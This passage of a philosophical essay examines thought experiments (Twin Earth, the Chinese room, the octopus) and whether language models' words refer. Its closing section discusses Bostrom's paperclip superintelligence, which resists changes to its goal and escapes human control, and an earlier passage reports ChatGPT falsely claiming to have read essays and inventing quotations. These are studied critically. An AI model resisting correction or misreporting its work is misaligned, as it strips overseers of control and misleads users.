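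Dennett also complained that these judgements depend on "folk concepts", the ideas people hold before they learn any science. Intuition pumps therefore tend to favour what people already believe, whereas science often overturns it. The encyclopedia gives Galileo's ship as a counterexample. Below deck on a smoothly sailing ship, people walk about, toss balls and watch birds fly just as they would in port. Galileo drew a principle from these everyday observations, and Einstein later built on it. However, Galileo's observations could be checked on a real ship.

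The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard went further than Dennett. Fehige and Stuart (2014), in *Introduction*, quote his claim that philosophers' made-up thought experiments "are not evidence at all" and only reinforce existing prejudices. He thought that evidence should have five features, all of which a thermometer reading has. The reading is reliable, because thermometers are usually right. It is shared, because different people read the same number, and repeatable, because they read it again if they look again. It is robust, because another kind of thermometer gives the same result. Finally, the temperature of the room causes the reading.

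Thagard describes an intuition as a feeling that a claim is true or false, which arises as the brain makes sense of a story. The feeling can arise whether or not the claim is true. He grants that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in established theories, but he objects to accepting a theory because a story makes it feel right. He blames this practice for false beliefs and, in the study of the mind, for theories that conflict with better-supported ones. His two most serious charges are that intuitions have no causal connection with what they are about, and that philosophers lack the experience that would make their intuitions worth having.

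The charge about causes is fair against some cases, but Putnam has an answer to it. Someone who judges that XYZ is not water has spent years speaking English, and has probably learned that fool's gold is not gold. Her judgement is partly caused by the habits of speech it is about, which is why linguists can work out the grammar of a language by asking its speakers which sentences sound wrong. No similar causal link exists between people's feeling that zombies are possible and whether zombies are in fact possible.

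Thagard thought that a person's reaction to a story is a reliable guide to the world only if they have dealt with that sort of thing before. In *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, Damper describes a case in which Einstein's reaction misled him. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues imagined a pair of particles that interact and then fly apart. Quantum mechanics seemed to imply that measuring one particle had consequences for the other, however far away it was. Einstein found this so contrary to common sense that he thought the theory must be incomplete, but experiments by Alain Aspect's group in 1982 largely supported his opponent, Niels Bohr. Einstein knew more physics than almost anyone, but no one had experience of separated particles behaving like that.

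Damper still considers the case useful because it gave later physicists something to test. He worries more about fields where no test will follow. An objection in the encyclopedia is that physicists cannot test frictionless planes either, but they can polish a plane and watch what happens as the friction falls. No similar series of gradual steps leads to a zombie. Lookalikes such as fool's gold are familiar, however, so Thagard's complaint about experience does little to weaken Putnam's argument.

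A thought experiment can also avoid the dispute by using only the assumptions of the theory it attacks. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball. The pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone and so should fall faster, but the slower musket ball should also hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. Aristotle's theory implies both results, which contradict each other. Thagard can welcome this as exposing a flaw in the theory. Putnam was also trying to expose a flaw in an established theory, but his argument requires the judgement that XYZ is not water, so Thagard cannot accept it without treating an intuition as evidence.

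### Twins made of water

Thagard also believed that chemistry had refuted Twin Earth. He relied on Christopher Grisdale's master's thesis, *Conceptual Change* (2010), which traces what people have understood by water from the ancient Greeks to the present.

Two objections come from chemistry. First, human bodies are largely water, so if Twin Earth has none, Oscar2 consists largely of XYZ and cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar1. Second, a different compound could hardly behave just as water does. Heavy water differs from ordinary water only by an extra neutron in each hydrogen atom, but it freezes at nearly 4 °C, and an animal dies if heavy water replaces enough of the water in its body. A liquid with its own complicated formula would surely differ much more.

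Putnam can meet the objection about bodies. He needed only two speakers whose thoughts and experiences match, and he told readers that his stories did not depend on the speakers being identical copies. His example of aluminium and molybdenum pans also avoids the objection, because human bodies contain almost none of either metal.

The other objection is harder to answer. When somebody raised Thagard's criticism in *be careful with thought experiments*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, several people replied that it missed the point because a counterfactual case isn't supposed to be real. The Philosophers' Magazine similarly defends a case much like Gettier's, from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, on the grounds that it only has to be possible.

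Everyone agrees that Dharmottara's case could have happened, but the chemical objection casts doubt on whether XYZ could exist. The easiest reply is that XYZ is at least metaphysically possible, but McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, shows that by 1990 Putnam no longer thought that talk of metaphysical possibility made sense. Putnam restricted questions about whether two samples are the same substance to situations with our laws of nature, and held that they are the same if and only if they obey the same laws. McDowell argues that this leaves the original verdict on Twin Earth without support. If we may consider only what our laws allow, and they don't allow XYZ, the story describes nothing that we could give a verdict on.

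Defenders can respond with examples that obey the laws of nature. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested jade. Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade because they look and feel so similar. One village might have only ever seen jadeite and another only nephrite, while a villager in each thinks of jade as a hard, waxy, greenish stone. The two villagers' concepts match even though their stones are different minerals, and the example requires no strange chemistry.

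Another participant proposed sugar of the opposite handedness. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. The idea does not work for water, whose mirror image is the same molecule, but mirror-image glucose tastes sweet even though our bodies cannot live on it. On a different forum, a user called Andrew4Handel had raised the problem about bodies, and someone suggested making Twin Earth out of antimatter, which would leave the chemistry unchanged.

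These repairs meet the chemists' objection, but they make Putnam's verdict less obvious. When mineralogists found that jade was two minerals, people went on calling both jade. Western diners who learn that their wasabi is coloured horseradish tend to say that it is not real wasabi. So when people discover what something is made of, they sometimes keep using the old word for it and sometimes don't, perhaps because a community partly decides how to use its words. Antimatter water would behave so much like ours that many people would call it a kind of water. The closer the substitute comes to something our laws of physics permit, the more like water it is, and the weaker our reason not to call it water.

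McDowell raises a related difficulty for Putnam, who came to think that natural kinds depend partly on our interests. McDowell argues that Putnam must then replace the single relation of "same substance" with several, each belonging to some theory. For example, jadeite and nephrite may be the same for someone interested in how a stone carves, while a geologist has reasons to separate them.

*Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* concludes that the story always depends on factual assumptions, so nobody can establish from an armchair that the concept of water depends on the thinker's surroundings. This seems right, but it damages Putnam's position less than it may appear to, because he never said that the meaning of a word could be settled without looking at the world, and his claim about the elm and the beech requires no armchair chemistry.

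### Asking other people

Thagard wanted evidence to be shared, and researchers can test whether people share the Twin Earth verdict. The psychologist Barbara Malt began this work in 1994 by asking people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contained. They gave higher estimates for some liquids they don't call water, such as tea, than for some they do, such as swamp water. Everyday use of the word "water" evidently depends on other things besides composition, including where a liquid comes from and what people do with it.

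Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested Putnam's story itself in *Water is and is not H2O* (2019). Participants tended to say that the Twin Earth liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Philosophers had assumed that ordinary people simply judge it not to be water, and had treated that judgement as a fact to be explained.

Jussi Haukioja and two colleagues reported three further experiments in a 2021 paper, *Reports from Twin Earth*. Ordinary speakers considered both a sample's appearance and its underlying nature when deciding whether a word applied to it. Their answers also came in degrees, and the more a new sample resembled familiar ones, the more willing they were to apply the word. Neither Putnam's account nor the view he attacked predicts that pattern.

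The philosopher Frank Jackson had already held that XYZ is water in one sense and not in another. His view, which he reached without studying participants, is close to what Tobia and his colleagues found people saying.

This damages some of Putnam's claims more than others. He said that on the correct rule nothing counts as water unless it is the same liquid as ours. If ordinary speakers also use the word more loosely, that rule describes only one of its uses. But his attack on the two assumptions needs only that one use, because the old theory was supposed to hold for every use of every word. If there is a sense of "water" in which Oscar1's word applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, then in that sense what is in their heads does not fix what the word applies to.

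When people flatly disagree about a case, they may be answering different questions. In 2004 Edouard Machery and three colleagues tested Saul Kripke's story about names. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt produced the mathematical proof for which Kurt Gödel is famous, and that Gödel stole it. He asked whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if all the speaker has heard about Gödel is that he found the proof. Kripke's answer was the man who was named Gödel, even though Schmidt found the proof. American students gave that answer about 57 per cent of the time, and students in Hong Kong about 32 per cent.

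This seems to count against treating Kripke's verdict as obvious. But the researchers asked whom the speaker was "talking about", which could mean either the person his word names or the person he has in mind, and later experiments with clearer wording got noticeably different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a 2018 survey by Stephen Stich and Tobia, which found that many philosophical intuitions vary between groups of people or shift with details that ought not to matter. Stich and Tobia still thought it much too strong to conclude that intuitions are worthless as evidence.

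Disagreement counts most when the question is how people use a word, because a theory then has to explain their usage. Agreement would not prove much about other questions. Damper notes that before Galileo nearly everyone would have said, wrongly, that a heavy weight falls faster than a light one in a vacuum. If everyone felt that a certain machine was conscious, or that it was not, we would learn how people use the word "conscious" and what they find natural to believe about machines, but not whether the machine was conscious.

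### Nearly two thousand publications

The philosopher Peter Unger thinks the whole Twin Earth debate was a waste of effort. In his 2014 book *Empty Ideas*, he reported that a search for "twin earth" had produced 1,941 items, including 1,571 articles, and he called much of this literature remarkably empty. He thinks philosophers imagine that they can tell a deeper story about the world than any scientist can by thinking about what they already know. In his view, they would have to engage with a great deal of science to say anything new and general about the world, and few do.

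Unger supported the charge with a Twin Earth story of his own. The chemist Lavoisier is about to discover that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and his twin is about to discover what XYZ consists of, when somebody switches them almost instantly. Each carries on with his experiments, and the twin discovers the composition of water. According to Putnam's followers, the twin had no thoughts about water when he arrived, since he had only ever dealt with XYZ, but this made no difference to his work. Unger concluded that whatever the two men have or lack in this respect is not worth arguing about.

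Nenad Miščević, in *In Defense of the Twin Earth*, replies that Unger has mistaken the subject. He says Twin Earth teaches us about our habits with words, not about liquids, since the chemistry in it comes from chemists. We can follow these habits for years without noticing them, as we follow rules of grammar. He also defends the number of papers on Twin Earth. Experimenters repeat an important experiment many times with small changes, and philosophers did the same with Twin Earth. Burge changed the example from water to arthritis and asked about thoughts instead of words. Jerry Fodor accepted that the twins' thoughts differ in one respect but argued that psychologists should care about the respect in which they match.

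Miščević objects that Unger is inconsistent to condemn thought experiments and then add another. This objection is weaker than his reply about the subject matter, because a person may use a method to show that it leads nowhere. Unger's story shows that a chemist's skill does not depend on which liquid his words apply to, but Putnam never said that it did. Suppose the newly arrived twin points to a lake and says "that is water", using the word as he learned it at home. His statement is false on Putnam's view but true on the older one, which is a real difference even if a chemist at work can ignore it.

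### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, has attracted the same complaints. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rulebook to look up which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rulebook is so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle understands none of it.

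He later set out the argument that the story supports in steps:

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols according to their shape.
2. A mind understands what its symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols according to their shape is not enough for understanding what they mean.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step. Searle does everything a computer would do to run the program and still does not understand Chinese, so the program cannot be what produces understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he claimed that no machine thinks merely because it runs the right program.

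Many critics replied that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the boxes, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what any of the characters meant.

That answer asks the reader to imagine a great deal. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter complained in their 1981 book *The Mind's I* that the story works by making an immense process look small. We picture a man leafing through a book and posting slips of paper under a door, and we see no understanding in that. But a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. If the man did one of these calculations every second without sleeping,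 he would need more than 4,400 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Nobody can imagine memorising such a program, so the feeling that one would still not understand Chinese is the kind of reaction that Thagard distrusts.

Paul and Patricia Churchland sharpened the objection in 1990 with an analogy to light. In the 1860s Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a sceptic had waved a magnet in a dark room. This would have produced electromagnetic waves, but the room would have stayed dark, and he might have concluded that such waves could never be light. He would have been wrong, because he was waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. We may be making the same mistake when we imagine Searle's room and find no understanding there.

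Searle replied that the comparison fails. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could discover that at some frequencies these include everything light does. A program's symbols only determine the next step, whether the program runs on silicon, water pipes, or a man with a book, so they have no hidden effects to discover. Running more steps, or running them faster, would not change this.

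This is a serious reply, but it relies on the third step of the argument without giving any new reason to believe it. If handling symbols can never amount to understanding, then speed and size are irrelevant. But the room was supposed to persuade people who were not yet sure of that. They can point out that a single brain cell does not understand anything either, and that nobody looking at one cell would guess what eighty-six billion can do together. Searle would say that brain cells have the right physical powers, though he did not claim to know what those powers were. So the story gives a good reason not to infer understanding from fluent answers, since it describes a way of producing them that might involve no understanding. It gives much less reason to think that no program could ever understand.

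Damper dismisses the Chinese room for a different reason. In 2006 he wrote that a program able to converse competently in Chinese was so far beyond the technology of the time as to be science fiction, and he asked what anyone could learn from imagining one. He preferred Roland Puccetti's suggestion to replace Chinese with chess, which programs could already play. Programs now answer questions in fluent Chinese, so that part of Searle's story is no longer far-fetched. This has not settled the dispute between Searle and the Churchlands, because both sides had assumed from the start that the program would work.

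## What Twin Earth implies about language models

Searle and the Churchlands were arguing about whether a program could understand anything. Twin Earth bears on the narrower question of what a program's words are about. When a language model writes that there is water in a lake, its sentence may be about a particular liquid, or it may be only a row of letters that people read that way. Twin Earth doesn't have to be likely to help here. It tests the claim that what goes on inside a language model settles what its words are about, and that claim is false if there could be even one pair of models that are identical inside but whose words are about different things.

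### Two copies of one program

Suppose a company on Earth trains a language model on everything people wrote in English before 1750, and a company on Twin Earth does the same with its own planet's English. Every writer on Earth had a counterpart who wrote the same words, so the two collections match letter for letter. As in Putnam's story, the date is early enough that neither planet had discovered the chemistry that would make the texts differ.

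Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in the text. If both companies use the same text, the same starting numbers and the same procedure, they end up with identical files. Both models output "water" when asked what fills the lakes. If the word refers to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, the contents of the file do not determine what it refers to.

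A program makes a better twin than Oscar does, because Oscar's body contains water and a file of numbers does not. A reader who still doubts that another liquid could pass for water can consider a more ordinary example. Suppose two village newspapers happen to print the same text for years, including a report that Mary Smith won the prize for the largest marrow, and each village has its own Mary Smith. Models trained on the two papers would also be identical.

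Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a similar pair, two physically identical beings that can think and use language but have no senses beyond the text they receive. He holds that the one on Earth refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. He is more guarded about real language models. Most of the disagreement is about whether they can refer to anything, but if they can, he sees no obvious reason why their surroundings would not affect what they refer to in the same way.

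### Words with a history

The usual reason to doubt that a language model's word "water" refers to water is that the model has never seen, touched or drunk any. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, respond with a story about a picnic where ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a friend called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one line he read, and that line was wrong, because Kurt Gödel found the proof.

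The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about him is true of Gödel. So Luke's knowledge cannot connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the name's history does, because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same line got the name from the same people. By this reasoning, the twin models' words refer to different things because the words of the people who wrote their training text did. The text on Earth came from people who lived among lakes of H2O.

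Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way that Luke does. Perhaps a member has to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the others use them. Small children have this intention even though they can't explain it, but ants do not. The paper ends with the case of Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. Izzy learns to use it and eventually writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he is using English, so isolation from the world does not seem to matter. But someone who doubts that models intend anything will say that Izzy's words count as English because he is a human being who wants to get out.

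The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tried to do without intentions altogether in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They argued that philosophers had built their theories of reference around human speakers, and that a theory for machines should drop whatever is peculiar to humans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote their rule that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. For the model on Earth, the dominant source of what people wrote about water is H2O.

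Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name is about a famous boxer, then by this rule a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This seems a good objection to the view that the training text alone determines whom a name refers to, since a clerk who used the name in the same conversation would be talking about the customer.

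### Libraries and librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by supposing that a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions and only passes on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine, because the marks on the copy come from marks the biographer made. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

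Unlike photocopiers, language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To account for these, Lederman and Mahowald consider some simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a text. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole string is a fluke and means no more than the ants' trail. Another program takes a sentence and replaces the names in it with other names. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They argue that this sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They think a language model preserves something more general, which they call intelligibility. A model produces sensible text when trained on sensible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

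This is the safest way to argue that the twins' words refer to different liquids, because it assumes so little about the machine. Two photocopiers, one on each planet, would also produce pages about different liquids.

The second half of the paper raises a difficulty for the comparison with libraries. Someone asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the model could not have copied the name's reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions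 whenever supposing so explains its behaviour well enough. For anyone who takes that view seriously, the example is some evidence that models have intentions. The evidence is not strong, because the invented name may get its reference from the words around it, such as "Committee of Public Safety", which has a long history of use.

The accounts give different results if someone takes a copy of Earth's model to Twin Earth. A user there asks whether the water in her glass is safe to drink, and the model replies that the water is safe. Under Cappelen and Dever's rule about training, the reply is about H2O, so it doesn't answer her question. Lederman and Mahowald also report another idea from the same book, that words can get their meaning from how readers would understand them, which would make the reply about XYZ. On Lederman and Mahowald's own account, a model copies words from the user's prompt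 as well as from its training text, so the answer may depend on which "water" it copied. A human visitor from Earth raises the same puzzle, since we would presumably say that his word had come to apply to XYZ after he had spent enough years on Twin Earth. Even if a word's history can settle what it refers to, it may be unclear which part of that history counts.

### The argument that models' words mean nothing

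Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. Their argument is short:

1. A word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

For the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window and says it is a bat, thinking it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention decided what "bat" meant. They also cite Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor, although the name reached him through the usual chain of speakers. On this view, a borrowed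 word keeps its reference only if the borrower intends to use it as the lender did.

The aardvark case shows that a new intention can cut a word off from its history, but not that a word loses its reference when no intention lies behind the particular copy. The case of the page that blew into the photocopier suggests that such a copy keeps its reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that photocopies have meaning, because the machine preserves what the author wrote. They deny only that a language model preserves meaning in the same way.

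They support the second premise with an account of how models work. A model first breaks text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. The model then learns which pieces tend to follow which. The same kind of program can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers identifies them as language. When a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we take the word to mean the animal because that is the most useful reading. They call this "ersatz" meaning, which the reader supplies by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

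The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. The model then combines each piece of text with the pieces around it, so it processes "bat" differently in an answer about mammals than in one about sport. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that models can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and argues that inherited reference is too thin an idea without an explanation of how a model's numbers select the right Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, so whether models have any is partly a matter of discovery. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that the internal states of Llama-2 models contain an orderly layout of places and times, but warns that such a match does not show that the model is representing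 the world. The second premise may still be true, but the way text enters the model does not establish it.

One direct reply to the argument is to deny its first premise. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that a sentence needs little to be meaningful, and that the conventions of English can give it meaning without a mind behind it. They describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT claimed to have read every word, and it quoted lines that she had never written. To complain that these claims were false, we have to take them to mean what such sentences normally mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the claims are false only on the most natural reading, which the reader supplies. So the complaint does not settle whether ChatGPT's output is meaningful, though the accidental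 photocopy still gives a reason to think that Stone and Stojnić are right about intentions.

### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a different imagined case in 2020 to argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It manages small talk, but when the woman at the other end reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

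The islander gets bad advice partly because the octopus has read so little. The islanders had presumably never discussed how to fight bears with sticks, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has processed a lot of advice about bears. But Bender and Koller's conclusion also rests on their definition of meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate by them. They argued that a system that receives only the words has no way to work out what the speakers intend.

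The Twin Earth argument also starts from the observation that the two models receive the same text, which does not determine whether "water" stands for H2O or XYZ. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner who has only the text cannot learn what the word means. An externalist concludes that the word's reference must depend on something besides what the learner has learned. Both can be right because, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, their own claim is about what a model's words refer to, while Bender and Koller's main claim is about what the model can learn.

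The two conclusions conflict only if we assume that a word in a system's output can't refer to anything unless the system itself has worked out what the word stands for. On that assumption, the octopus's "bear" and both models' "water" refer to nothing. If we drop it, the octopus can send a message about bears while being ignorant of them. Putnam rejected the same assumption for people when he argued that his word "elm" referred to elms even though he could not tell an elm from a beech. Anyone who wants to keep it for machines has to explain why machines should be treated differently.

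Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, relies on this premise in a case similar to the twin models. He imagines two communities in entirely different worlds, perhaps people and intelligent ants, whose languages happen to have the same words with the same statistics. A model trained on one language could not determine which community's concepts its words expressed, and he concludes that its words are detached from any meaning. But Oscar in 1750 could not have determined whether he lived among H2O or XYZ, and his word still applied to H2O. Nissani also assumes too quickly that his case is possible. He argues that whatever exists is possible, but the existence of one community shows only that a community like it is possible, not that ants could share our word statistics while sharing none of our concepts. Putnam's two planets avoid this difficulty because they are alike in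 everything that anyone in 1750 wrote about.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the sceptical case without an imagined world. It argues that models learn patterns in what people say about the world and never reach the world. An externalist can accept this description and still hold that a model's words refer, just as Luke could refer to Peano with only a line of text about him.

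A third view is that the twins' words mean the same thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and people can learn from text how those concepts relate to others. The twin models have learned the same relations for "water", so by this standard they mean the same thing by it. This is the internalist position that Putnam attacked, and people who found his verdict on the Oscars unconvincing can hold it about models for the same reasons.

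### What a model's internals leave out

If externalism is right, we can't learn everything a model's words are about by examining only the model. This matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what an AI system does by studying its internal workings. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the long-term aim of producing a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain move will achieve it. He raises Twin Earth as an objection to his own proposal. Logs made only from the twin models' internal workings would have the same entries and would not show which liquid each model's entries were about.

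Researchers found an internal unit linked to the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Text and pictures of the bridge activate it, and when researchers strengthened its activity, the model talked about the bridge constantly. They could label the unit because they already knew which bridge the text and pictures came from. On a planet with a duplicate bridge, the same unit would need a different label. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's theory has a similar implication. As Rhee reports it, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and acquired the function of doing so through a selection process such as training. The finished model's file does not contain a record of that process.

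Chalmers offers three ways around the problem. Researchers can study facts about the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. They can restrict themselves to "narrow" content, the part of a thought that depends only on what is inside the system. Or they can mix the two, using the surroundings where they know them and otherwise writing something like "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks this would sacrifice little explanatory power.

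He is surely right about predicting what a model will write, because the twin models respond to the same prompt in the same way. But someone checking what a statement is about needs more than the file. Suppose an inspector finds that the model trained on a village newspaper would write, if prompted, that Mary Smith stole her prize marrow. The inspector cannot tell from the file which Mary Smith the sentence accuses. He would have to find out which village's newspaper the company used.

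### Reference without understanding

None of this shows that a language model understands the word "water". Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. A photocopier can produce pages about Shakespeare without knowing who he was. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The researchers could all have accepted the externalist verdict on the twins and still disagreed about this.

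Chalmers addresses thinking directly, but his conclusion is also limited. He examines the argument that language models cannot think because thinking requires senses and they have none. To challenge the claim that thinking requires senses, he imagines a "pure thinker", an AI system without senses that first judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that if something is conceivable on the face of it, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a specific reason not to, and he finds none here. Such a system could not think about water or Barack Obama, because it would have no connection with either. If it could also read and write, sentences about Obama would supply that connection, but it still would not fully grasp what red is.

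Van Inwagen's caution about zombies also applies to the pure thinker, since we know too little about thinking to be sure that a pure thinker is possible. Even if it is, the case removes only one reason for denying that language models think. Chalmers says he has not argued that they do.

The twin models are no help with consciousness either. If consciousness depends only on what happens inside a system, then either both models are conscious or neither is, and we can't tell which from the story. The twin models are also no help in judging danger, because two identical programs that receive the same instructions and control the same equipment will do the same things, even when their words refer to different liquids. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's output is meaningless, a computer that runs the output as a command will still carry it out.

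## The case for reasoning from imagined AI disasters

What a powerful machine does depends on its goals, and even a very intelligent machine might have absurd ones. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers mean well but make a mistake in designing its goals, and its only goal becomes making as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change this goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then begins converting the rest of space.

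The story is a counterexample to the claim that any highly intelligent machine would be wise or kind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains that people believe this because they think of intelligent people as sharing certain motives and expect benevolence to come with intelligence. But if intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, the paperclip machine is highly intelligent. Like Twin Earth, the story can refute a general claim even if it is unlikely.

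Bostrom's paperclip story supports his advice to choose a superintelligence's goal carefully, but he did not offer it as a forecast, and it doesn't show how often careful people would get the goal wrong. In the same paper, he found nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity. He argued that such a machine would not deliberately give up its friendliness, for the same reason that the paperclip-making machine would not give up its own goal. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect us from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

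### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the story is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple machine might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

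A machine could know all about ethics and not care if, as the philosopher David Hume held, a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argued, a machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Both points are replies to the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and then want to do it.

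Bostrom also separated intelligence from any richer notion of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom argued that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis.

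Bostrom explained in a footnote that, under the orthogonality thesis, nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether silly or humane. Elsewhere in the paper he did claim that a machine that only counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values, but the thesis does not support this claim about engineering.

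*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend a modest claim about what is possible but then rely on a stronger one about what is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than it is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who bases a forecast on the paperclip machine alone, but it is not an objection to the modest claim.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the argument for catastrophe fails even before anyone asks how likely a bad goal is. They reconstruct its standard form from two premises:

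1. AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The two premises are supposed to show that AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon argue that the first requires general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking and presumably includes asking whether one's goals are worth having. They find the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If the premises use "intelligence" in these different senses, the conclusion does not follow. They argue that at least one premise is false if both use the word in the same sense.

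A defender can reply by using the instrumental sense throughout. An agent good enough at achieving its goals could also overcome people who stood in the way. It would need to understand ethics well to predict how people would react to it, but a confidence trickster understands loyalty well and uses that knowledge to cheat people.

This reply makes the argument valid. But the first premise then means that skill at achieving goals would be enough to escape human control. The paperclip story assumes this without proving it. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They disagree with Bostrom about whether such a machine could threaten everyone.

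### Stories that expose a gap

People who argue from extreme scenarios often use them to find gaps in arguments for safety, a more modest aim than predicting disaster. Someone who says that a design is safe claims that it will not cause a catastrophe in any situation it may face. A coherent story in which it does cause one shows that the argument for safety has left something out.

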